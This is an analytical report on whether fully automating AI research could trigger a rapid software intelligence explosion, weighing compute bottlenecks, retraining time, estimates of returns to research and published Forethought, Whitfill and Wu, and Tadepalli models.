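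Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports on a 2025 survey of 25 AI experts. All but two thought an intelligence explosion could follow if AI took over AI research, and 20 considered this kind of automation a severe and urgent risk. The sample is small, and experts who think automation could cause an explosion may still think full automation is decades away.

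The dates depend mostly on which tasks are used as the starting point. According to Anthropic, the length of the tasks that AI can do has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow about 90-fold between April 2026 and June 2028. On METR's tasks, Mythos Preview could do at least 16 hours of human work with a 50% success rate, and three hours with an 80% success rate. Those lengths would grow to about eight months and seven weeks of full-time work, respectively. At either success rate, a company would still need its researchers unless the AI could also tell which of its projects had failed.

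Full automation comes much later if the projection starts from the 15 minutes in OpenAI's data for July. If that figure also doubled every four months, OpenAI's models could do less than two days of real research unaided by June 2028, with an 80% success rate, and would reach two months of work around the end of 2029. But Naam found no sign of such growth in the first seven months of 2026, so the doubling is still an assumption for the tasks that matter most to premise (4).

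## Whether a fixed stock of chips would hold research back

Fully automating research would add AI researchers but no chips, and those researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. In Forethought's scenario, 900 times as much thinking would have to be done with the same compute. Premise (5) is that research would speed up greatly anyway.

### Why research needs compute

Researchers can rarely work out by reasoning alone whether a new training method is better than the old one. They train a small model with each method, compare the results, and repeat the comparison with larger models if the new method looks promising. Once they have enough improvements, the company has to train a new leading model, which occupies many of its chips for months. (A shortage of training data could slow research too, although Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues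 that it wouldn't stop an explosion.)

If the company uses 10% of the chips in the large data centre of 2026 for experiments, a guess by Inference Magazine, those chips perform about 10<sup>24</sup> operations a day. One experiment at 1% of the scale of the year's largest training run would occupy them for ten days, so the company could finish only two in four weeks. In the same time, it could run about 2,800 experiments at a hundred-thousandth of the scale. It could run more by taking chips away from its customers, but that would be a one-time gain, and its AI researchers also need chips to run on.

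### The ceiling on the speed-up

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function:

Y = (aK<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − a)L<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Here K is compute for experiments, L is thinking, and Y is the research effort they produce together, which sets the pace of progress. The weight on compute is a. The number ρ, which can't exceed 1, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The further ρ falls below zero, the more the scarcer input limits Y. The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1/(1 − ρ), so σ is 1 when ρ is 0.

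Let K and L both equal 1 just before full automation, give them equal weights, and set ρ to −0.2. With K fixed, the formula becomes

Y = (0.5 + 0.5L<sup>−0.2</sup>)<sup>−5</sup>

As L grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, and Y approaches 0.5<sup>−5</sup>, which is 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32. So even unlimited thinking could not make research more than 32 times as fast.

At ρ = 0 the formula becomes K<sup>0.5</sup>L<sup>0.5</sup>, so research speed has no ceiling, and a hundred times as much thinking makes research ten times as fast. When ρ is above zero, thinking can eventually replace experiments altogether. The table shows the research speedup in each case.

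| Increase in thinking | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 100 times | 6 | 10 | 17 |
| 900 times | 10 | 30 | 88 |
| 1 million times | 24 | 1,000 | 42,000 |
| Unlimited | 32 | no limit | no limit |

A hundredfold software gain in four weeks requires software to improve 26 times as fast as it does now. That takes 676 times as much thinking at ρ = 0, which is less than full automation provides in Forethought's scenario, but about 7 million times as much at ρ = −0.2. The three columns barely differ for a tenfold increase in thinking, so a company whose AI has only begun to add to its researchers' work can't easily tell from its own progress which column applies.

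The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. At ρ = −0.2, it is about 410 with a weight of 0.3 and only 6 with a weight of 0.7. Duplicated effort could lower the ceiling further. If the pace of progress rises only as Y<sup>0.6</sup>, a ceiling of 32 falls to 8.

### What AI companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how AI companies divide their money between chips and people. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages. If companies respond by using twice as much compute per employee, σ is 1. If they use more than twice as much, σ is above 1, because they can easily replace people with compute. If they use less than twice as much, σ is below 1, because extra compute is of limited use without more people.

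They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each, they estimated the number of employees, the average wage, the rental price of compute and the amount of compute used for research. They then analysed the data in two ways.

In the first analysis, K is the number of operations available for research. The estimate of σ is 2.58, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6. With equal weights, 900 times as much thinking would then make research about 300 times as fast.

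In the second, K is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its leading model, calculated as research compute divided by the compute used for training. Whitfill and Wu tried this because larger models may need larger experiments. They estimate σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking adds nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments. Even if σ were about 0.7, near the top of the wider margin of error, the speed-up would stay well below ten times with equal weights.

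The results differ because a single operation became much cheaper relative to wages, while training runs grew so quickly that the price of an experiment at their scale rose faster than wages. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. This suggests that compute can replace labor if the relevant price is that of an operation, which fell, but that companies can't do without compute if the relevant price is that of a large experiment, which rose.

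Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This especially weakens the second analysis, because the assumption makes the number of large experiments constant. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Both results held up in several checks, such as leaving out 2024, but these couldn't make up for the missing data.

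There is some reason to prefer the second analysis. If the first were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed its estimate, but the estimate changed completely. If the second analysis is right, it counts against premise (5). Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, software progress can keep accelerating only if improvements get easier to find as software gets better. They consider this implausible, because human researchers alone could then produce an explosion.

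But they also treat all thinking as the same. Between 2014 and 2024, companies could hire more people, but not people who thought 30 times as fast or had far better judgement than anyone else, so their spending is much weaker evidence about the value of better researchers than about the value of more researchers.

### How much faster researchers expect to go

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* draws on interviews in which the forecasters asked AI researchers how they would manage with a tenth of their compute, since full automation would leave each researcher with much less. Forethought reports that the researchers thought their progress would be about 40% slower.

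If each further tenfold cut in compute slowed researchers by another 40%, those with 1/900 of their usual compute would still work at about 22% of their normal pace. Nine hundred of them would do about 200 times as much as one researcher does now, or about 50 times as much after Forethought's discount for duplicated effort. AI 2027 estimated a speed-up of 21 times, using additional assumptions of its own.

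The interviews don't rule out a low ceiling, however, because a 40% loss is compatible with very different values of ρ. It implies a ceiling of nearly 5,000 if ρ is −0.2, but only 13.5 if ρ is −1. To tell these apart, one would have to know how researchers manage with a thousandth of their compute, which is much further from anyone's experience than a tenth.

Forethought compared this estimate with several others. Five AI researchers' estimates of how much full automation would speed up overall AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times, with an average of 5. Forethought doubled this to get the speed-up in software, because it assumes that software accounts for half of progress. The same researchers gave higher numbers when asked about each source of the gain separately.

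| Method | Speed-up in software progress |
| --- | --- |
| Five researchers' overall estimates | 10 times |
| The same researchers' estimates for each source of gain | 28 times |
| AI 2027's interviews about less compute | 21 times |
| Formula with ρ = 0 | 15 times |
| AI 2027's analysis, for AI that matches the best programmers | 5 times |
| AI 2027's analysis, for AI that matches the best researchers | 417 times |

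The last two rows differ so much mainly because the best researchers are better at deciding which experiments to run, so they waste less compute. This connects premise (5) to premise (2). If AI researchers are only fast and numerous, the chips are likely to hold them back, but they could make much more progress if they also had better judgement than people.

Forethought settled on a range from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. It chose lower numbers than most of the methods gave because weaker AI will probably have made the easiest improvements before full automation arrives. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, expects less of a speed-up before full automation than it used to. This is a large part of why it now forecasts fully automated coding about three to five years later than before.

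A hundredfold software gain takes a year at 2 times the present pace, three months at 8 times, and just over three weeks at 32 times. Forethought treats each doubling of the initial speed-up between 2 and 32 times as equally likely. Without further acceleration, a foom in four weeks would need an initial speed-up of at least 26 times, which has only a 7% or 8% chance under that assumption. A foom is still possible from a lower starting speed, but only if progress then accelerates sharply.

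Forethought also mentions a thought experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind AI 2027. If an AI company would progress far more slowly with 30 times fewer researchers, each thinking 30 times as slowly, then perhaps having 30 times more researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, would speed it up just as much. This doesn't follow if research needs both thinking and compute. At ρ = −0.2 with equal weights, cutting thinking to 1/900 makes research 88 times slower, whereas multiplying it by 900 makes research only 10 times faster.

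### Getting more out of each experiment

The most common reply to the argument that a fixed stock of chips would limit research is that AI researchers could learn more from the same chips. They could find mistakes in the code before an experiment starts, choose ideas more carefully, and test them on smaller models.

Suppose bugs currently ruin half of a company's experiments, and only one in ten of the ideas it tests is good. If AI eliminates the bugs, the same chips produce twice as many usable results. If AI also raises the share of good ideas to three in ten, each usable result yields three times as many improvements on average. If it also cuts the compute each test needs to a fifth, the three changes together have the same effect as 30 times as much compute. In the formula, K rises from 1 to 30 and the ceiling rises from 32 to 960, so 900 times as much thinking makes research about 120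 times as fast instead of 10 times.

The first two gains soon run out, because a company can do no better than having no bugs and only good ideas. In this example, the two gains together could be worth at most a 20-fold increase in compute. Human researchers already save compute by thinking, so the value of ρ should partly reflect these savings. The reply works only if AI can save much more compute than people have so far. In one early result, mentioned by Whitfill and Wu, Google DeepMind's AI agent AlphaEvolve discovered improvements to algorithms that cut the time needed to train a language model by only 1%.

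Using smaller experiments has no such obvious limit. In the second analysis by Whitfill and Wu, a company that can predict full-scale results from experiments a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many informative experiments. They assume this ability stays constant. If AI researchers got better at predicting from small experiments, the number of informative experiments could grow without new chips.

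Better software could also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a company could train equally good models with a tenth of the compute, it could run ten times as many experiments with models of that quality. At ρ = −0.2, the ceiling would rise from 32 to 320. Whitfill and Wu point out that this doesn't help if experiments have to keep up with the leading model, because that model benefits from the same improvement and the two gains cancel out. To avoid this, the company could temporarily stop improving its leading model and use the gains to run more copies of it, which would give it more researchers of the same quality.

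### Breakthroughs that only pay off at scale

Small experiments can mislead because some methods save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. The clearest example is the transformer, the 2017 network design that nearly all language models use. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. They trained versions of both with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

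The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target for predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If the trend continues, the factor is about 77 at the compute developers used in 2017 and about 350 at the compute they used in 2023, even for an early version of the transformer.

Most later refinements were much less valuable. Gundlach and colleagues tested changes to the transformer's components, and most cut the compute needed by less than half. Together, these refinements seemed to help about equally at different scales. Their gains also overlapped, since the separate gains from all the changes tested, including the transformer itself, multiply to 21.7 times, but combining the changes gave a gain of 7.9 times. A large AI workforce that found hundreds of small improvements in small experiments might therefore gain much less than it expected.

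Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold gain in training efficiency from 2012 to 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes that help more as compute grows. One was the transformer, and the other was the switch to the Chinchilla rule from an earlier rule that trained large models on too little text. The estimate extrapolates from tiny models to training runs many thousands of times larger. Better settings for the LSTM, the older architecture, could shrink the transformer's measured advantage. The study also doesn't cover post-training or measure the effect of better data.

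In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, James Tillman worked out what this could mean for a company with fixed compute. He used an earlier version of the study, in which efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew. If all training runs had stayed at 10<sup>18</sup> operations, efficiency would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. Most of that smaller gain came from a single discovery, the transformer, without which progress at that scale would have been far slower still.

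Tillman thinks even this may understate the importance of scale. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Gundlach and colleagues count this as a twofold gain at every scale. Tillman cites one study that found a 7-fold gain at 10<sup>22</sup> operations and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10<sup>20</sup>. Their estimates differ, but both studies found that the gain grows with compute.

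A company that already uses these designs can't get the same gains from them again. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM kept growing after 2017 because training runs kept growing, and that source of progress would stop on a fixed stock of chips. Gundlach and colleagues show that the past rate of progress can be misleading. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but if the design is worth a constant factor of two, the series doesn't improve at all relative to ordinary transformers of the same size.

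The forum post *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* takes the study as strong evidence that an explosion through software alone is unlikely, or would at least be slow. Tillman is less sure, because if each increase in scale makes new algorithms useful, past progress at small scales is weak evidence of how many discoveries remain to be made at the scale of today's largest training runs. A company that stopped adding chips in 2026 would still have far more compute than anyone had when the transformer appeared, and researchers have had little time to explore what works at that scale.

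The harder problem may be finding such algorithms. If 30,000 AI researchers shared a tenth of the chips in the 2026 data centre equally, each would have about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a day, roughly a thirty-millionth of the largest training run. That would have been more than enough to notice the transformer, which already had a 28-fold advantage at about 10<sup>17</sup> operations in the figures Tillman quotes. But it would be too little to notice a method that becomes useful only at 10<sup>24</sup> operations. To find one, the researchers would have to pool their compute and use most of it to test a few ideas, so good judgement in choosing those ideas would matter much more than the number of researchers.

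Small experiments can also make a method look better than it is. Tillman cites a study of data filtering, which removes poor text before training. Filtering helped in small runs, but its benefit shrank as compute grew, until it was best not to filter. AI researchers who tested ideas only on small models could build their next leading model with many changes that make it worse.

The evidence is mixed. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company with limited hardware, whose algorithms let it match leading models with less compute. Much recent progress has also come from post-training, for which nobody has comparable measurements. Tillman expects that training models by rewarding correct answers also works better at large scale, partly because a small model seldom produces a correct answer to reward, but he calls the evidence inconclusive.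 AI companies have the best data, and in a podcast with Tom Davidson, Forethought argues for publishing it.

### Waiting for training runs

Even if experiments required no compute, the company would still have to train new models to benefit from many of its discoveries, and a single three-month training run would be too slow for a foom.

A company can use a gain in training efficiency to shorten training instead of improving the model. Suppose its current model took 100 days to train, and its researchers have since made training 100 times as efficient. On the same chips, the company could spend another 100 days training a model with 100 times the effective compute, or one day training a model only as good as the current one. A compromise is to spend ten days training a model with ten times the effective compute. Ten days is short enough for a foom, but saving that time uses up half of the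 efficiency gain, measured in orders of magnitude. On the average estimate from Ho and colleagues, the remaining tenfold gain is equivalent to a little over a third of the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

Shorter runs may also reduce the advantage of methods that work best at large scale, because the ten-day run uses only a tenth as many operations. A company can't speed up training indefinitely by splitting the work among more chips, because each adjustment to the model depends on the previous ones.

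Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would slow the loop. Its rough central guess is that, without retraining, software has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, the company needs a sixth doubling to halve the length of its training runs, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. But if software had to double only once to double the pace, retraining would raise this to two doublings and make acceleration take twice as long. Retraining therefore causes the largest proportional slowdown in the fastest scenarios, the ones that could produce a foom.

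This calculation assumes that training runs have been getting shorter as progress sped up. Forethought also built a simple model of a more sudden change, in which AI takes over research while training still takes 100 days. Software efficiency at first doubles about once a month, and the company in the model splits its research compute evenly between looking for better algorithms and repeatedly retraining its AI. The table shows how many months pass before software grows without limit in the model, though in reality progress would reach some limit before then.

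| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run 100 days | Retraining, first run 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

In this model, retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under 10 months unless training runs get shorter beforehand or the company can greatly improve its AI without retraining it. Growth is slow in the first weeks, and most of it comes near the end. In one example with 100-day runs, the effective compute used to train the AI rises only 1.6-fold in the first 60 days, the period in which a strict foom starts. Two months of extra training add little to an AI that has already had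 more than three.

The company could avoid the wait by improving a finished model. It could write better instructions for the model, give it better tools, fine-tune it, or reduce the computation it needs for each token. Forethought left these improvements out of its calculations that include retraining, but accepts that they could allow a very fast explosion if they were large enough.

Past improvements of this kind have been large. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change from ordinary language models to reasoning models was worth as much as 10 times the pre-training compute. Developers can make this change through post-training, without starting from scratch. But reasoning models take more compute to run. A loop that had to finish within weeks would need several improvements this large, preferably ones that don't take more compute to run.

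## Whether each improvement speeds up the next, and how fast

Even if AI did all of a company's research and had enough chips to test its ideas, progress could slow down. Every improvement makes the AI better at research but also uses up one of the easier discoveries. Premise (6) is that the gain in ability outweighs the growing difficulty, so that each round of improvement takes less time than the one before. A foom needs more than this, because progress could speed up slightly every year for decades without producing a large jump within weeks.

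### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper put the question in terms of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking an AI gains by using its thinking to improve its own software. Self-improvement runs away only if that return is large enough. Nobody had seen an AI improve itself like this, so Yudkowsky looked for evidence elsewhere, including in human evolution and chess programs.

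Natural selection keeps random changes that help, and better brains don't make it much better at finding more of them. Yet it kept improving our ancestors' brains for millions of years, and Yudkowsky saw no sign that returns had fallen sharply. He argued that if roughly constant effort could produce steady gains, effort that grew with each gain would produce accelerating ones. But nobody can measure how much better each generation was at thinking. The objection that brains also got bigger applies here too.

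People draw opposite conclusions from the progress of chess programs. The ratings of the best programs rose by roughly the same number of points each year, even though their computers were getting exponentially faster. A post on the blog of CITP, Princeton University's centre for information technology policy, describes this as diminishing returns and considers it very plausible that designing machines has them too. If an AI's intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of that intelligence, then after a time T its intelligence is roughly proportional to T log T, which is barely faster than linear growth. The post concludes that Good was wrong to say that self-improvement would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion.

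However, chess ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one, so a program that gains the same number of points each year multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by the same factor each year. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that the same record is linear in rating points but exponential in odds. Intelligence has no agreed scale, so most researchers now study software efficiency instead.

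### When progress accelerates

The usual equation comes from the economist Charles Jones, who used it in 1995 to describe how research drives economic growth. Forethought applies it to AI software:

dS/dt = aR<sup>λ</sup>S<sup>1−β</sup>

S is the level of software, dS/dt is how fast it rises, R is research effort, and a is a constant. If researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, λ is below 1. If improvements get harder to find as software gets better, β is above 0.

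Research effort combines thinking, L, with compute for experiments, C:

R = L<sup>α</sup>C<sup>1−α</sup>

This is the case in which ρ is 0, so a fixed stock of chips puts no ceiling on research speed. The exponent α is the weight on thinking. After full automation of AI research, AI does all the thinking, and L rises in proportion to S while C stays the same. Replacing L with S and dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate of software:

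(dS/dt)/S = constant × S<sup>λα−β</sup>

The returns to software research, r, equal λα/β. As software improves, the growth rate rises if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1.

The parameter r is the number of times software doubles when the total amount of thinking ever put into it doubles. Suppose r is 2 and the AIs have just doubled that total. Software is now four times as good, so they do four times as much thinking per day. Doubling the total again requires only twice as much thinking as the last doubling, so it takes half the time. If r is 1, the next doubling takes as long as the last. If r is 0.5, software has improved only 1.4-fold, and the next doubling takes 1.4 times as long.

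When r is below 1, software keeps improving after the jump in speed from full automation, but more and more slowly.

### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over the same years. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, collects efficiency figures from several fields. Training efficiency doubled every 16 months in image recognition, every 4 to 6 months in translation, and every 25 days for the video game Dota, though the Dota figure covers only a short period. For language models, Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling time of 6 months, which is between an estimate of 8 months that leaves out post-training and one of about 4 months that includes some savings from cheaper hardware.

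Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year, or doubled every ten months. That makes r about 1.6 if software efficiency doubles every six months, and about 1.2 if it doubles every eight.

The table gives the main published estimates, as Tadepalli compares them.

| Estimate | Field | r | Range |
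| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024 | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | several | not given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

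Most central estimates of r are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. The measures of research effort are also crude. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill counted published papers, which misses ideas borrowed from other fields, and a count of one company's staff misses what the company learns from outsiders. If the effort that mattered grew more slowly than these measures, r is higher than the estimates.

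Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden made a series of adjustments to reach 1.2, the figure Forethought uses in its simulation. They started with computer vision because it has the best data.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training makes models more capable, which is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
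| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer pick the easy discoveries that each larger scale of hardware opens up | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 as software moves closer to its effective limit | 1.2 |

The range of 0.4 to 3.6 is simply a factor of three either side of 1.2. Davidson and Houlden treat each doubling of r within that range as equally likely, which gives about a 60% chance that r is above 1.

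The doubling of r from 1.4 to 2.8 is among the weakest steps. It assumes that when a company uses a twofold gain in training efficiency to build a better model, that model is as useful as four times as many copies of the old one. The evidence comes from small machine learning experiments and studies of how much people's productivity rises with ability. As a check, Forethought also estimates r for efficiency alone and gets a value between 1 and 2, but this leaves out the later reductions for fixed compute and fixed hardware scale. Applying those reductions in the same proportions gives 0.4 to 0.8, so Forethought's case for acceleration depends on better models being more useful than additional copies.

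### How much fixed compute lowers r

In the past, AI companies added researchers and chips together. AI that improves its own software on fixed hardware can add only thinking, so estimates based on past progress would overstate how much improvement the extra thinking would produce.

Whitfill and Ho estimate that about two-thirds of AI companies' research spending goes on compute. If the companies divide their money sensibly and the formula with ρ = 0 is right, the weight on thinking is one-third. Increasing thinking by 1% then raises research effort by a third of a percent, and r falls to a third of its previous value. Their estimate of r drops from 1.89 to about 0.6 for language models, and from 1.26 to about 0.4 for computer vision. In that case, progress on fixed chips would slow after the initial jump.

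Davidson and Houlden made a much smaller reduction, from 4 to 3. They argue that the most important experiments use nearly as much compute as training a leading model. Since leading models have grown along with the supply of chips, companies can't run many more of these experiments than before. Past progress therefore didn't depend on having more of them, and keeping the number fixed would slow future progress only a little.

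This argument is reasonable, but it creates a problem elsewhere in Davidson and Houlden's model. Their equation assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, while Whitfill and Wu found one near zero when they counted compute in large experiments. If large experiments are what matter, the past data need less correction, but it is much less plausible that thinking can keep replacing compute.

### From r to days

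The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how long it takes. Forethought's simulation adds a starting speed and another number, p, which equals λα. It measures how many times the pace of progress doubles when the amount of thinking suddenly doubles. Forethought's central estimate is 0.3, from a λ of 0.6 and an α of 0.5, with a range of 0.15 to 0.6. Each doubling of software then takes

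2<sup>p(1/r − 1)</sup>

times as long as the one before.

Forethought assumes that software currently doubles every three months. It estimates that training efficiency doubles about every six months, but counts each of those doublings as two because better models are worth more than extra copies. An eightfold speed-up from full automation cuts the first doubling to about 11 days. With r at 1.2 and p at 0.3, each later doubling takes 0.966 times as long as the one before, so the second is less than half a day shorter than the first.

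Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software, so to match three years of overall progress, the loop has to produce six years' worth of software progress, or 24 doublings. The table shows how long those doublings take if p is 0.3 and software never reaches a limit.

| r | Starting at 2 times today's pace | Starting at 8 times | Starting at 32 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 5.8 years | 530 days | 130 days |
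| 1 | 3 years | 270 days | 68 days |
| 1.2 | 2.1 years | 190 days | 47 days |
| 3.6 | 320 days | 80 days | 20 days |

The median case takes about 190 days. The fastest case in the table takes about 20 days, and raising p to 0.6 shortens that to 11. Even a loop that is slowing down can get through several years of progress quickly if it starts fast enough. With a starting speed of 32 times today's pace and an r of 0.8, it takes about four months.

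The full simulation includes an effective limit, and each doubling lowers r by a fixed amount until r reaches zero there. If the limit is 11 years of overall progress away, Forethought's central value, r starts at 1.2 and falls below 1 after about 15 doublings. Progress speeds up until then and slows afterwards, and the 24 doublings take about 220 days instead of 190. On the central estimates, the acceleration is mild and temporary, and most of the extra speed comes from the initial automation of the research.

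Forethought ran the simulation many times with values drawn at random from its ranges.

| Overall progress | Chance of fitting into one year | Chance of fitting into four months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

It rounds these to 60%, 20%, 40% and 10%, and says readers shouldn't trust the exact numbers. The figures are also conditional on full automation, with no pauses for safety checks or legal review. The one-year or four-month period can come at any point in the rise, not just at the start. Forethought thinks 30 years of progress in one year would need a major new paradigm.

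In another version, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before full automation. The chance of ten years' progress within one year rises from about 17% to 32%, partly because this version starts earlier, when Forethought assumes r is higher and the limit is further away.

A version that allows for retraining gives almost the same results, even though retraining slowed the loop considerably in Forethought's other model. This version lets training runs get shorter whenever progress speeds up, and it assumes that the starting speed already accounts for training time. The 41% chance of three years' progress within four months therefore depends on the company having found a way to avoid long training runs by then.

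### How much the loop helps in four weeks

The published results stop at four months, but the same equation can be applied to a shorter deadline. At today's rate of tenfold a year, the strong scenario's hundredfold gain would take two years, or eight doublings in Forethought's model. If progress starts at 8 times today's pace, with r at 1.2 and p at 0.3, those doublings take 81 days, compared with 91 days if the pace stayed at its starting level.

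The eight doublings would take 32 days even if improvements never got harder to find (an infinite r) and p was at the top of its range, so higher returns alone don't bring the time down to four weeks. A company that started at 16 times today's pace could finish them in 28 days, but it would need an r of about 1.6 with p at 0.6, or more than 4 with p at 0.3.

Without acceleration, Forethought's range of starting speeds gives a hundredfold gain in four weeks a 7% or 8% chance. Including its ranges for r and p, and ignoring the effective limit, raises that to roughly 11%. Acceleration adds only a few percentage points because it builds up over many doublings, and four weeks leaves little time for that. A strict foom depends more on the size of the first jump in speed than on premise (6), which matters much more for a rise that lasts several months.

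### Better AI or more of it

Tadepalli, an economist at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, objects that in the standard equation, enough weak researchers equal one strong one. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

His own model divides research into many tasks. It defines capability as the share of those tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as how much work AI does on them with a given amount of compute. It holds the number of human researchers and the stock of chips fixed.

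Lasting acceleration requires returns above 1 on both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, AI takes over more tasks, but the same amount of AI labour has to cover all of them.

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the research workforce about 2.4-fold. He divides the logarithm of the first figure by the logarithm of the second to get returns on efficiency of 1.07. For capability, he starts from METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can do has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. He estimates that each doubling of task length automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people, and calculates returns on capability of 3.45.

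He then drew each input at random from a range of plausible values 200,000 times. His condition for a software intelligence explosion, that both returns are above 1, held in 49% of the draws. Only the capability return was above 1 in 37%, only the efficiency return in 7%, and neither in 7%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence and the data are too poor to support a precise figure.

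The largest source of uncertainty is how fast efficiency is improving, with estimates in his sources ranging from 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning everything else put together.

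The capability condition may be less secure than 3.45 suggests. It fails if the length of tasks AI can do doubles more slowly than about every 15 months. On METR's tasks, that length is doubling much faster. But Naam found that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's models could do unaided grew almost not at all over the first seven months of 2026, and these tasks are closer than METR's to the ones in Tadepalli's model.

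Tadepalli's model leaves out compute for experiments, which makes an explosion look more likely than it should. If AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would count that only as greater efficiency at that task, which could make an explosion look less likely. The model doesn't apply after full automation, because it always leaves some tasks to people. It gives no dates, because Tadepalli defines an explosion as lasting acceleration at any speed.

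### Whether today's loop is strong enough

Forethought asks what would happen after AI had replaced every researcher. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They multiply three numbers, and the loop is strong enough if the product is above 1.

The first factor is the return to research, which the paper sets at 1 because it assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. The second is how much better algorithms raise AI's abilities, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The paper estimates that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. The third is how much more research the company gets done for each point added. This has to be at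 least 15% for the product of the three factors to exceed 1.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so the loop requires Anthropic's research to become 15% more productive from that switch alone. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain over a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of 9% per point, a little more than half of the required 15%.

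Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is probably too high. They also cite METR's survey of technical workers, who thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. With those figures, the loop would need to be about 4 to 7 times stronger, which is close to Naam's estimate that it must become 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Naam expects AI to do research autonomously eventually, but doubts this would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

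The result also depends on the rate of software progress. If efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold, while research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall from 15% to 7%, and Anthropic's self-reported gain would already exceed it. But a tenfold rate doesn't fit well with the rest of the calculation. At that rate, software alone would have added 15 points a year to the index, and fast-growing training compute should have added many more, yet Anthropic's models gained only 16 points in over a year.

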